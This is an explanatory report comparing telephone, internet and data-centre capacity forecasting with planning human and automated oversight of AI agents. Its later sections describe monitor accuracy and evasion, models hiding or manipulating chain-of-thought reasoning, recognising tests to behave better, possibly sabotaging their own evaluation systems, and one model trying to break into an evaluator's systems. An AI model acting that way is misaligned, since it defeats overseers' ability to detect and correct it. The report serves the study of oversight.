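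The origin of the 100-day figure is still disputed, though both sides trace it to UUNet, a large internet carrier. On a network engineers' mailing list, Yu (2010) recalled that the figure described UUNet's own traffic over a limited period, and objected to the suggestion that anyone had deliberately misled the public. Odlyzko (2010) replied that from 1997 to 2001 UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the company's capacity. In both accounts, other people applied one company's figure to the whole internet. If Odlyzko is right, they also mistook growth in capacity for growth in traffic.

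As with hiring reviewers, a long lead time magnifies the error. Suppose a carrier needed two years to build a network and expected traffic to double every 100 days. It would have built for 158 times its current traffic. If traffic had instead doubled every year, the carrier would have needed capacity for only four times its current traffic, less than 3 per cent of what it built.

Carriers could waste money even if they did not take the claim so literally. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) says that belief in very fast growth encouraged heavy investment in telecommunications. The crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded the traffic. Much of the fibre that companies had laid for future customers sat unused.

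### How the Bell System corrected its forecasts

Bell expected its forecasts to be wrong and set up routines to correct them. At least once a year, it forecast the load on every trunk group (a set of lines between two exchanges). A single run could cover up to 100,000 groups (Pack and Whitaker, *Kalman Filter Models for Network Forecasting*, 1982), and the results influenced how Bell spent several billion dollars a year on construction.

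Between the yearly forecasts, staff used recent traffic measurements to find groups of lines with poor service and add lines to them. Bell called this demand servicing. *Trunk Demand Servicing in the Presence of Measurement Uncertainty* (1980) describes its purpose as making up for errors in the forecasts used to plan the network.

The old forecasting method multiplied a group's latest measured load by a growth factor, such as the average for the exchanges at each end, so an unusually high or low measurement directly affected the next year's plan. The typical error in a measured load was between 5 and 40 per cent, according to Moreland (1982), in *A Robust Sequential Projection Algorithm for Traffic Load Forecasting*, and an individual group's growth typically differed from the average by about 6 percentage points.

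The new method was a Kalman filter, a technique that engineers had developed for control problems and used to track aircraft. It compares each new measurement with the forecast for that year and corrects the forecast by only part of the difference:

new level = forecast + α × (measurement − forecast)

new yearly growth = old yearly growth + β × (measurement − forecast)

The next forecast is the new level plus the new yearly growth. Suppose Bell expected a load of 100 on a group growing by 10 a year, but measured 130. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, the new level is 115, the new growth is 19 and the next forecast is 134. The old method, with a growth factor of 1.1, would give 143. If the extra 30 was a measurement error, the true load next year will be 110, so the filter's forecast is 24 too high and the old method's is 33 too high. If the extra load was real, next year's load will be 140, so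 the filter's forecast is 6 too low and the old method's is 3 too high.

Larger values of α and β therefore improve forecasts when demand has really changed and worsen them when the measurement was wrong. Moreland found that settings chosen for the wrong amount of noise could make forecasts about 20 per cent less accurate than the old method. Bell chose compromise values that worked about equally well whatever the amount of noise. These values cut the typical error of one-year forecasts by about 10 per cent on average over five years, and a field test supported the result. Bell's researchers also tried filters with up to eight variables, but none consistently outperformed the simple one that tracked only level and growth.

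The filter had a separate rule for extreme readings. If a measurement was too far from the forecast, the program replaced it with the nearest acceptable value, on the assumption that it was a recording or wiring error. If the next year's reading was also extreme in the same direction, the program treated this as a real change and restarted from the new level.

The gains were larger for what Bell called special services, such as private lines for businesses. In the Bell System Technical Journal (1982), A. Ionescu-Graff tested a version of the filter on past records from two Bell companies. The old system's one-year forecasts placed about 12 per cent of circuits in groups that did not need them, and the filter reduced this to 7 per cent. But it left about as many groups short of circuits as before, so it lowered spending without improving service. The test left out the manual corrections that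 Bell's forecasters made to the old system's results, so the gain in practice may have been smaller.

Fresh data helped most with short-term forecasts. *A Short-Term Forecasting Algorithm for Trunk Demand Servicing* (Szelag, 1982) used measurements from the months before the busy season to predict its peak. For trunk groups with a seasonal pattern, forecasts made shortly before the peak had half the error of the simpler yearly filter, but those made a year ahead had only 20 per cent less. Szelag recommended keeping the yearly filter for planning and using the seasonal one to catch its mistakes.

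### Planned reserve

Bell also kept spare lines, partly by design and partly because demand servicing added lines to overloaded groups but generally did not remove them from groups with too many. Suppose a group needs 100 lines every year, and each year's measurement is equally likely to be 90 or 110. The company brings the group up to 110 lines after the first high reading and removes none after a low one. After three years, there is a seven in eight chance that the group has 10 spare lines.

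This policy is sensible in a growing network, because the company may need the spare lines the next year, but it can become expensive. Neal (1980), in *Blocking Distributions for Trunk Network Administration*, warns that random variation in the measurements can make provisioning unstable and leave costly excess reserve capacity. More accurate forecasts therefore allowed Bell to hold less spare capacity without worsening service.

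Bell could relax an explicit standard when it had to manage with less. Before the Second World War, New York Telephone provided enough lines between exchanges that only one call in a hundred was delayed during the busiest hour. In wartime it allowed two in a hundred, and *An Aspect of the Dialing Behavior of Subscribers and Its Effect* describes the company's study of how far it could reasonably go. One danger was that enough callers responding to delays in the same way at once could tie up shared equipment and slow a whole exchange.

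The relaxed standard saved less than it might seem. By the usual formula for blocked calls, a group of lines carrying an average of 20 calls at a time needs 30 lines to block one call in a hundred and 28 to block two, so doubling the blocked calls saves about 7 per cent of the lines. But managers knew how much service they were giving up, and they would not have known if the standard had drifted as delays grew.

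### From operators to automatic switches

Before automatic switching, an operator had to connect each call by hand, so companies needed more operators as calls increased. By the mid-1960s Bell was handling 251 million calls every working day. If an operator could connect 1,000 calls a day, Bell would have needed about 250,000 operators to connect them all by hand, and nearly 38,000 more after another year of 15 per cent growth. Automatic switches let callers dial for themselves, so the number of operators no longer had to rise with the number of calls.

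The change from manual to automatic switching took most of a century. The first commercial automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Farley reports that Bell replaced its last local cord switchboard, on Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. Some operators still connected long-distance calls by hand after that. Customers could also delay the change. In Virginia City, Nevada, most subscribers resisted dial service because they liked their old wooden telephones.

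Automatic exchanges still needed people, but for maintenance. Strowger switches, an early design that stayed in use for decades, required a lot of preventive maintenance by skilled staff. The simpler X-Y switch needed much less, and one couple travelling in a motor home serviced hundreds of rural X-Y exchanges a year. Staffing now depended more on the number and design of exchanges than on the number of calls.

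Automation did not prevent shortages either, because a company that automates its switching still has to forecast how many switches it will need. The exchange that failed Benton & Bowles in 1969 was the first of New York's three fully computerised exchanges and one of its most overloaded.

### What carries over to AI oversight

Most telephone calls need the same thing from the network, a line for a few minutes, so a planner who knows that calls will rise by 10 per cent can work out almost directly how many lines to add. Someone planning the review of flagged agent records also has to forecast how long the reviews will take, and one record may need ten minutes while another needs a week of expert work.

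Bell also had far more data. Ionescu-Graff could test the special-services filter on about 61,000 records of past demand, while a safety team may have a dozen kinds of work and a year or two of history for each. Even so, each of Bell's series usually covered only three to five years, which is one reason its researchers preferred simple methods with compromise settings. The same choice makes even more sense for a safety team, which has too little data to tell whether a complicated model is good or just fit past demand by chance.

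Special services resemble AI oversight more closely than ordinary calls do. More than 80 per cent of special-service groups had fewer than ten circuits. Demand often stayed level for months and then jumped, probably because a large customer had moved in or out. Demand for a team that tests for biological risks may jump in the same way when a model crosses a capability threshold. Ionescu-Graff's method treated a jump as real if it was large for the size of the group and the next month's change did not largely cancel it. In a group of ten circuits, an increase of four was large enough. A safety team could use a similar rule to decide whether a surge in alerts calls for more staff, but it would need to respond to a serious alert long before the next month's figures arrived.

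Past data help little in forecasting work that is entirely new. *Packet Switch Provisioning* (1989) notes that telephone companies often understood new services too poorly to forecast them accurately, and shows how to allow for that uncertainty when deciding how much equipment to provide. AI developers face the same problem when forecasting the work needed for the first tests of a new dangerous ability.

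Bell's yearly forecasting cycle would be much too slow for AI. Ordinary telephone demand was growing by about 4 per cent a year and special services by about 9 per cent, so a forecast could stand for a year without going far wrong. Work that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold in a year. Bell's filter also relied on demand growing by roughly the same amount each year, so a safety team would have to apply it to the logarithm of demand. If the team waited for two extreme yearly readings before accepting a change, the work would grow more than sixfold in the meantime.

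The internet case is a warning about which numbers to extrapolate. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the capacity to run agents measures supply, as UUNet's figure may have, and the monthly doubling of OpenAI's spending on agents comes from one company in an unusual period. Outsiders also have about as little data on agents as they had on internet traffic in the late 1990s.

Telephone companies also had the advantage of customers who noticed shortages. Callers heard busy signals, complained to regulators and, in one case, bought a page in the New York Times. Demand servicing could work because a shortage of lines showed up in the next traffic measurements. A shortage of reviewers prompts no complaints, so a safety team that wants to correct its forecasts the same way has to measure what its reviewers miss.

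## What did data-centre and electricity forecasters get wrong?

The claim that internet traffic doubled every three months also appeared in forecasts of electricity demand. Peter Huber and Mark Mills repeated it in Forbes in May 1999, in an article that *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints in full. They estimated that the internet used about 8 per cent of US electricity and that computing as a whole used about 13 per cent. They thought it reasonable to project that computing would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

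### Half the grid

That projection did not fit the article's other figures. Huber and Mills wrote that US electricity use was growing by about 3 per cent a year, or 34 per cent over ten years. Even if computing had taken all of that growth, its share would have risen from 13 per cent to only about 35 per cent. For computing to reach half, everyone else would have had to cut their electricity use by almost a quarter.

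Their estimate of current use was also far too high. Mills had calculated it in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, checked it item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999). They used measured data where they could find it and cut the total about eightfold. The table shows the largest items in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

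| Equipment | Mills | Corrected | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | Power use typical of a supercomputer |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Websites counted as servers |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 1,000 watts per PC instead of at most 200 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Most exchanges much smaller than assumed |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | Too much power and too many hours |

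Mills counted mainframes using trade data that included any computer costing more than $350,000. He assumed that each drew 125 kilowatts, plus another 125 kilowatts for cooling. The laboratory's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues estimated that a typical mainframe drew about 13 kilowatts and its cooling half as much.

Mills's estimate of the electricity used by web servers was about 25 times too high because two errors multiplied. He did not account for one server hosting many websites, so his server count was about five times too high. He also assumed that each server used about five times more power than it did.

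Mills defended his figures before a congressional committee in February 2000, arguing that official statistics counted most digital equipment under "other". Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, replied that nearly two thirds of that category was an accounting correction. He put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3 per cent of US electricity, compared with Mills's 13 per cent. He also noted that growth in electricity sales had slowed since 1995, from 2.6 to 2.1 per cent a year, while internet use was growing rapidly.

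By 2010 data centres used about 2 per cent of US electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out computers in homes and offices, but including them could not have raised the share to half.

### Why efficiency broke the forecasts

A simple way to forecast energy use is to multiply two quantities:

energy use = activity × energy per unit of activity

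Forecasters can often see activity growing because companies report sales and traffic. The energy used per unit of activity is harder to observe, so forecasters may assume that it stays constant or improves at a steady rate. In the 2010s it fell almost as fast as activity grew. Eric Masanet and colleagues showed in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that the computing output of the world's data centres rose several-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose by only about 6 per cent. They criticised widely cited but "simplistic" analyses that had missed these efficiency gains.

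If output rose sixfold, for example, the energy per unit of computing must have fallen by about 82 per cent. Better chips account for some of this, but operators also wasted less electricity on mostly idle servers. Suppose a server draws 400 watts when working and 200 when idle. If it works 10 per cent of the time, it averages 220 watts, so doing the work of one fully used server takes 2,200 watts. If it works 40 per cent of the time, it averages 280 watts, and the same work takes 700.

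Cooling and other building equipment add to that. In 2007 many data centres used two to three times as much electricity in total as their computers did, according to slides by the laboratory's Arman Shehabi (Shehabi (2025), in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*). If the ratio also falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the total for a full-time server's worth of work in this example drops by 81 per cent, from 5,500 watts to 1,050, without any improvement in the chips.

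Savings of this kind run out. A server can't work more than 100 per cent of the time, and a building can't use less electricity than the computers inside it. Once a building uses only 1.5 times as much electricity as its computers, perfect cooling would save at most another third. A forecaster who extrapolated the efficiency gains of the early 2010s would therefore also have been wrong, by predicting too little electricity use.

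### Three reports and two turning points

The laboratory's reports to Congress show how hard such changes are to predict. Shehabi's slides compare each report with the trend at the time.

| Report | Recent trend in US data-centre electricity | If the trend continued | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Doubled between 2001 and 2006 | Another doubling by 2011 | Up about 36% from 2005 to 2010 |
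| 2016 | Nearly flat from 2008 to 2014 | Flat to 2020 | Up by about a quarter from 2016 to 2018 |
| 2024 | Roughly tripled between 2014 and 2023 | 325–580 terawatt-hours in 2028 | Not yet known |

The 36 per cent figure comes from Koomey's *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010* (2011), which found that use in 2010 was significantly lower than the 2007 report had predicted. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* forecast growth of only 4 per cent between 2014 and 2020. It included scenarios in which use fell, but none in which AI grew rapidly.

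Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* dates the rise in data centres' electricity use to 2017, when servers with AI chips became numerous enough to affect the total. US data centres used about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023, which was 4.4 per cent of US electricity use. Their use from 2018 to 2020 exceeded every scenario in the laboratory's 2016 report. That report had also put use in 2014 at 70 terawatt-hours, which the laboratory later revised to about 60.

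The latest update of the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and forecasts 649 in 2030, with a range from 521 to 843. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how heavily the servers are used. In 2024 the laboratory assumed that servers running trained AI models operate at 40 per cent of their maximum on average. Industry experts then said the true figure was probably much lower, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours, and the central forecast now assumes 20 per cent in 2030. If that figure and the power the servers draw when idle were both 30 per cent instead of 20, the 2030 total would rise by 133 terawatt-hours, more than twice what all US data centres used in 2016.

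Chip counts have also become a less reliable measure of growth. Between one set of market forecasts and the next, the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 fell by as much as half, which on its own would have suggested that the boom was fading, but expected revenue rose substantially. Suppliers are selling fewer but more powerful and expensive chips, and the forecasters had partly changed what they counted as one chip.

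Shehabi thinks forecasts for the next three or four years can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but that any longer forecast is "anyone's guess". This is a problem for electricity companies, which may need ten years to get a new power source approved and built.

### Utilities raise their forecasts

American electricity use grew by only 0.2 per cent a year in the 2010s. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilities now expect growth of 5.7 per cent a year until 2030. In 2022 planners expected peak demand to grow by 24 gigawatts over the following five years. They raised that forecast to 38 gigawatts in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 15 times the peak demand of New York City, and data centres account for around 90 gigawatts of it.

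The revisions continued in 2026. *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand* (Banner Press, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 megawatts, more than four times the record of 85,508. State officials agreed that the figure was probably too high, and the operator planned to revise it.

Part of the problem is that a company can build a data centre almost anywhere with power and a fast connection. *Get a Load of This* (2025), by the energy research group RMI, notes that companies often approach several utilities at once to get the best price and terms. Suppose a company applies to four utilities for one 300-megawatt data centre. If each utility puts the full amount in its forecast, the national total includes 1,200 megawatts for a project that needs 300. If each counts a quarter of it, the total is right but every local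 forecast is wrong, because three utilities each plan for 75 megawatts they won't need and the fourth is 225 short.

Duplicate requests can also make demand appear to grow faster than it does, because companies have more reason to apply in several places when power is scarce. If the number of real projects rises by 20 per cent while the average number of applications per project goes from two to four, the utility receives 2.4 times as many applications. If it extrapolates from them, it will overestimate the growth in demand.

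Nobody has published a count of the duplicates, but there are signs that they matter. Microsoft accused the utility Georgia Power of overestimating demand by including projects that had not yet chosen it as their supplier. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' total of 90 gigawatts was probably about 25 gigawatts too high. They compared it with one analyst's estimate of 65 gigawatts, based on expected chip shipments, and with a tracking database that listed about 60 gigawatts of scheduled projects. Delayed projects and exaggerated requests, rather than duplicates, may explain some of the gap, and the analyst's estimate dated from mid-2024, before much of the recent growth in AI.

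In the one direct check, demand exceeded the forecast. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, compared its 2025 forecast of new large loads with actual demand that July. In the four areas with records, demand was 8,167 megawatts, 8 per cent above the forecast of 7,566. In Dominion's area in Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres, it was 12 per cent above. But this forecast was for the same year, when most of the data centres must already have been built, whereas duplicate requests inflate forecasts for later years, when companies have yet to choose a site.

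Regulators and grid operators have begun to ask for better evidence. According to R Street's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, PJM now seeks some minimum commitment from large customers before it counts them. Some utilities require contracts that set a maximum demand and a timetable for reaching it. A Pennsylvania law passed in November 2025 puts load forecasts under state oversight (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report*, 2026). These measures help with requests that may never turn into actual demand. They do less to help forecasters deal with changing technology and the lack of past data on facilities of this kind, a problem that Wilson and Meyer describe in *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025).

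### How earlier load forecasts turned out

RMI compared actual peak demand from 2006 to 2023 with the forecasts that US planning areas had filed with the federal regulator. On average, forecasts were 8 per cent too high five years ahead and 17 per cent too high ten years ahead. Both errors correspond to overestimating growth by about 1.6 percentage points a year. This is large relative to the growth they forecast, since planners who expected demand to grow by nearly 2 per cent a year in the 2010s saw almost no growth.

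The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Customers Pay When Big Utilities Make Big Errors In Electricity Forecasts* found larger errors in a smaller sample. It covers seven of the ten largest US utilities and reports that the average forecast was 17 per cent too high after only three years. All the errors were overestimates. The institute is a critic of monopoly utilities and looked at few companies, so RMI's average is the better guide to the industry.

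RMI gives three reasons for the bias. Forecasters underestimated improvements in efficiency, as they did with data centres. Many utilities also earn a regulated return on what they build, so a high forecast helps them justify profitable investments. And people blame a utility for a blackout, while few customers can trace a higher bill to a forecast made ten years earlier. The first is an honest mistake and the other two are incentives, so it is hard to say how much of the error was deliberate.

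However, the errors did not shrink with experience. RMI puts the average overestimate of demand for 2012 to 2023 at 23 per cent, although by then planners had seen several years of demand falling short of their forecasts. These errors favoured building too much capacity.

An AI developer mostly has the opposite incentives. It earns no regulated return on reviewers and gets little credit for the incidents they prevent. If incentives explain much of the utilities' bias, a developer is more likely to underestimate how much oversight it will need, though this is only an argument by analogy.

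### Cloud companies run short

Utilities may have been planning for too many data centres, but cloud companies, which rent out computing power, reported shortages of it between 2024 and 2026. In October 2025, Google said that demand for its AI chips exceeded supply and that even its eight-year-old chips were fully in use, according to a news report that Smith and colleagues cite. Memory chips also ran short in 2026.

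Google's figure and the 20 per cent that Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers seem to conflict, probably because they measure different things. Customers may have reserved every chip even though each chip does little computing outside busy hours. A safety team could likewise confuse reservation with use by assuming that reviewers with full calendars spend all their time on review.

Cloud operators plan for the busiest hours because customers expect an answer within seconds. If servers run at 20 per cent of their maximum on average, the operator has bought five times the computing power it would need if demand were perfectly steady. Training runs can wait, so operators can keep training machines at around 80 per cent. An operator that expects its work to shift from training models towards running them therefore needs more machines for the same amount of computing.

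They also have to plan several purchases with different lead times. Chip orders typically reach six months to two years ahead. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and new power supply can take up to ten. The scarcest of these sets the limit:

usable capacity = the smallest of what the chips, the memory and the power supply allow

The shortages are weak evidence that cloud companies underestimated demand, because some may have ordered enough and then had to wait for a supplier. Ordering more chips would not help a company that has chips for 100 units of computing, memory for 80 and power for 60. It could run only 60 units, even if it had forecast customer demand perfectly.

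As power has become scarce in the main data-centre regions, operators have started to look first for sites with available power, including in places with few data centres. Some build their own power stations. Wilson and colleagues report that the 9 per cent of planned US data centres with on-site generation make up a third of the planned capacity. Microsoft signed a contract that will restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and Google is testing how its data centres could use less electricity when the grid is under strain.

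Cloud companies also have reasons to avoid building too much. A utility can often recover the cost of a surplus power station from its customers over decades, and telephone carriers that laid too much fibre could hope to use it later. But Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in service for only about five years, so a chip that sits idle for a year loses about a fifth of its useful life, and its owner bears the loss.

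### The equivalent for oversight

Data-centre forecasters went wrong when the electricity needed per unit of computing changed. The corresponding figure for oversight is the hours of human review per hour that agents run.

Suppose a developer's agents run for 10,000 hours a week and every 100 agent hours need one hour of human review, so the review team has 100 hours of work a week. If agent activity grows 4.6-fold in a year, at the same rate as the world's capacity to run agents, and nothing else changes, the team will need 460 hours. If better filters also halve the review needed per agent hour, it will need 230. If the agents instead take on riskier work that needs three times as much review, it will need 1,380. Even with a perfect forecast of agent activity, the planner would be unsure of the review hours needed by a factor of six.

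Data centres' experience in the 2010s suggests that efficiency gains can offset growth only when that growth is moderate. Computing rose sixfold over eight years, or about 25 per cent a year, and operators kept energy use nearly flat by cutting the energy used per unit of computing by about 20 per cent a year. If reviewers cut the work needed per unit of agent activity by 20 per cent in a year when that activity grew 4.6-fold, their total work would still grow 3.7-fold.

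A new kind of work can reverse the trend while it is still a small part of the total, as AI servers did in 2017. If 98 per cent of a team's cases take half an hour and 2 per cent take ten hours, the average is about 41 minutes. If the share of ten-hour cases rises to 10 per cent, the average rises to 87 minutes, and the team has about twice as much work from the same number of cases. A planner who tracked the ten-hour cases separately would notice the change sooner than one who tracked only the average.

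Forecasters can also count the wrong unit. Mills counted websites when he needed to count servers. A safety team could make a similar mistake by counting alerts instead of incidents, since several monitors may flag the same event. If each agent does more, the number of agents may become as misleading as the number of chips.

The comparison with data centres is limited because agents keep running without review, whereas a server stops without electricity. When data centres did more computing with the same energy, they had therefore become more efficient. If review hours per agent hour fall, the reviewers may have better tools or may just be reviewing less thoroughly. The ratio alone doesn't show which, so a developer that extrapolates it may build past neglect into its next forecast.

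## Can automated monitoring and testing close the gap?

A developer can reduce the human review needed per agent hour, without neglecting anything, if other AI systems do most of the checking well. This is well worth trying because monitors run on the same kind of chips as the agents they watch, so a company can expand both by buying more chips, whereas a new reviewer takes months to find and train. Monitors also work through the night, and a developer can improve all of them at once by switching to a better model. If they need a fixed amount of computing power per unit of work, such as the 20 per cent OpenAI reports, they can keep up with any growth in agent activity, much as automatic switches let telephone companies handle more calls without a matching increase in operators.

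The cost of monitoring stays low only if a cheap model can monitor an expensive one, and early evidence suggested that it can. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, during coding tasks. GPT-4o was effective at spotting reward hacking, and reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported the same advantage for newer models.

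### How accurate are the tools?

METR tested monitors by giving agents a second task alongside an ordinary software task. Another model monitored the agents' actions and had to flag any agent doing anything beyond the software task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent, so a monitor that works well today may do worse against next year's agents unless the developer upgrades it too.

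The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. In one case, staff had set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off an ordinary security alert.

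Other tools help people read long records. One test of AI research ability produced a record of almost 13 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that divides such a record into phases, labels what the agents were doing and links each label to the original text. For this test, it showed that the agents had mostly done operational work and written up a manuscript, with little sign of time spent developing hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues warn that evaluators who use AI to interpret records still make many choices, so two teams could draw different conclusions from the same run.

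A single accuracy figure can't describe how well a monitor works. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that a monitor can fail even when the reasoning it reads is honest, because the task is too hard for it to judge. In a security test, a panel of language models fell short even though it had the correct answer to compare with. Specialists or monitors with better tools might have done better, so the paper recommends stating which monitor a result applies to, how the researchers tested it and what kind of failure the monitor was meant to detect. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

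### How many reviewers does a monitor need?

Suppose a developer's agents run a million sessions a day, monitors flag 0.1 per cent of them, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each flagged case. That makes 1,000 cases and 250 hours of review a day. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the developer needs 42 reviewers each day. If each reviewer works five days a week, covering all seven days takes 59 people, not counting any reserve for surges.

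The flag rate matters as much as the number of sessions. The table keeps everything else the same and rounds the number of reviewers up.

| Sessions flagged | Cases a day | Review hours a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 125 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 | 42 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1,250 | 209 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 417 |

42 reviewers could keep up with a 4.6-fold increase in sessions over a year only if the flag rate fell to about 0.02 per cent. A developer can reach that rate with a better monitor or simply by flagging fewer sessions.

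The second option, raising the threshold for a flag, saves on payroll, but the extra violations it misses don't appear in the company's records. Suppose ten of the million sessions contain a serious violation. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions finds nine of the ten and raises about 1,000 false alarms. With a higher threshold, it might raise only 100 false alarms but find six violations. The team then needs five reviewers instead of about 42, but misses four violations a day instead of one.

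A second AI monitor could check the flags before people see them. If it removed 95 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms and kept eight of the nine real problems, three reviewers could handle the remaining 58 flags a day. Developers can't assume a second monitor would work this well, since Anthropic's second filter discarded most of the real problems in two cases.

Rare violations also make the work tedious. With nine real cases among about 1,000 flags, a reviewer who handles 24 cases a day sees a real one about once a week. Reviewers may start dismissing flags by habit, which may also be why the code reviewers approved more changes as they gained experience. If they wrongly dismiss a third of the real cases, they will catch only six of the nine violations the monitor found. More reviewers would not fix this unless each handled fewer cases. A manager could measure the problem by adding known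 violations to the queue. Two a day for each reviewer would take up about 8 per cent of review time.

Some oversight work involves reviewing a long argument rather than a stream of flags. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing one that Google DeepMind wrote for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). If every model needed a new review like this, 30 releases a year would take about ten person-years. A large company could afford that, but it would have to find people with the right expertise.

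The reviewers needed knowledge of other industries to find some of the weaknesses. Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would have to match the best humans at acting covertly before it could cause severe harm. The reviewers replied that severe harm can happen without concealment, citing Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. AI tools can help look for such counterexamples, but the reviewers warn that relying too heavily on AI could gradually weaken a company's safety systems and leave openings for a later model to exploit.

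### Who checks the monitors?

Automation moves some of the human work from reading cases to checking monitors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one violation in a hundred, a developer has to plant about 300 violations and have the monitor catch every one. The developer needs a separate set for each kind of violation. If a realistic case takes five hours to build, each set takes 1,500 hours, and a new model may misbehave in ways the old sets don't cover.

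Real incidents provide another check, but they are few. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search for test records in which its models could have reached the internet, and scanned about 141,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that this search missed a set of records. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. The later scan of 481 million records found all four incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan.

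Adding monitors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of violations get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 5 per cent get past both, and if they miss exactly the same violations, the second adds nothing. A monitor built from the same model as the agent, or trained on similar data, may well make the same mistakes as the agent. Simple controls that don't depend on a language model, such as blocking outbound network traffic, are less likely to fail for the same reason as the monitor. Models also help to build the tests they take. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug their own evaluation systems, and warns that a misaligned model could sabotage such systems.

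Automated tests can also understate misbehaviour because models may recognise them. METR reports that models usually do, and that they behave better as a result. Tools such as Anthropic's Petri, in which one model probes another's behaviour in simulated situations, make it easy to run many tests, but running more tests does not correct this error. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real sessions, recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well whenever it does, testers will find misbehaviour in only 0.1 per cent of test sessions.

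METR is considering tools that detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. It is also considering more realistic simulations, though it is unsure they are feasible. It may also study how companies could track and investigate misbehaviour in real use. That would make up for some of the weakness of testing, but oversight would then depend more on monitoring.

### Why reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable

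Monitoring has problems of its own. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company has bet mainly on reading models' chain of thought. If a company rewards a model for its results but never rewards or penalises its reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that the company would never come under pressure to make that reasoning look good.

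OpenAI can rely less than before on monitoring models' written reasoning, partly because models can manipulate it and can do more without writing it out. Pachocki also points out that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and the company has to supervise many of those messages.

Developers can also train on the chain of thought by mistake. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning, but in spring 2026 the company found that it had happened in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the problem to several wrong settings.

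Later research supports the points about manipulation and unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) and some design changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Pachocki was one of the researchers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

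UK AISI published independent evidence on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In May, the institute had predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties have weakened "faster than we anticipated".

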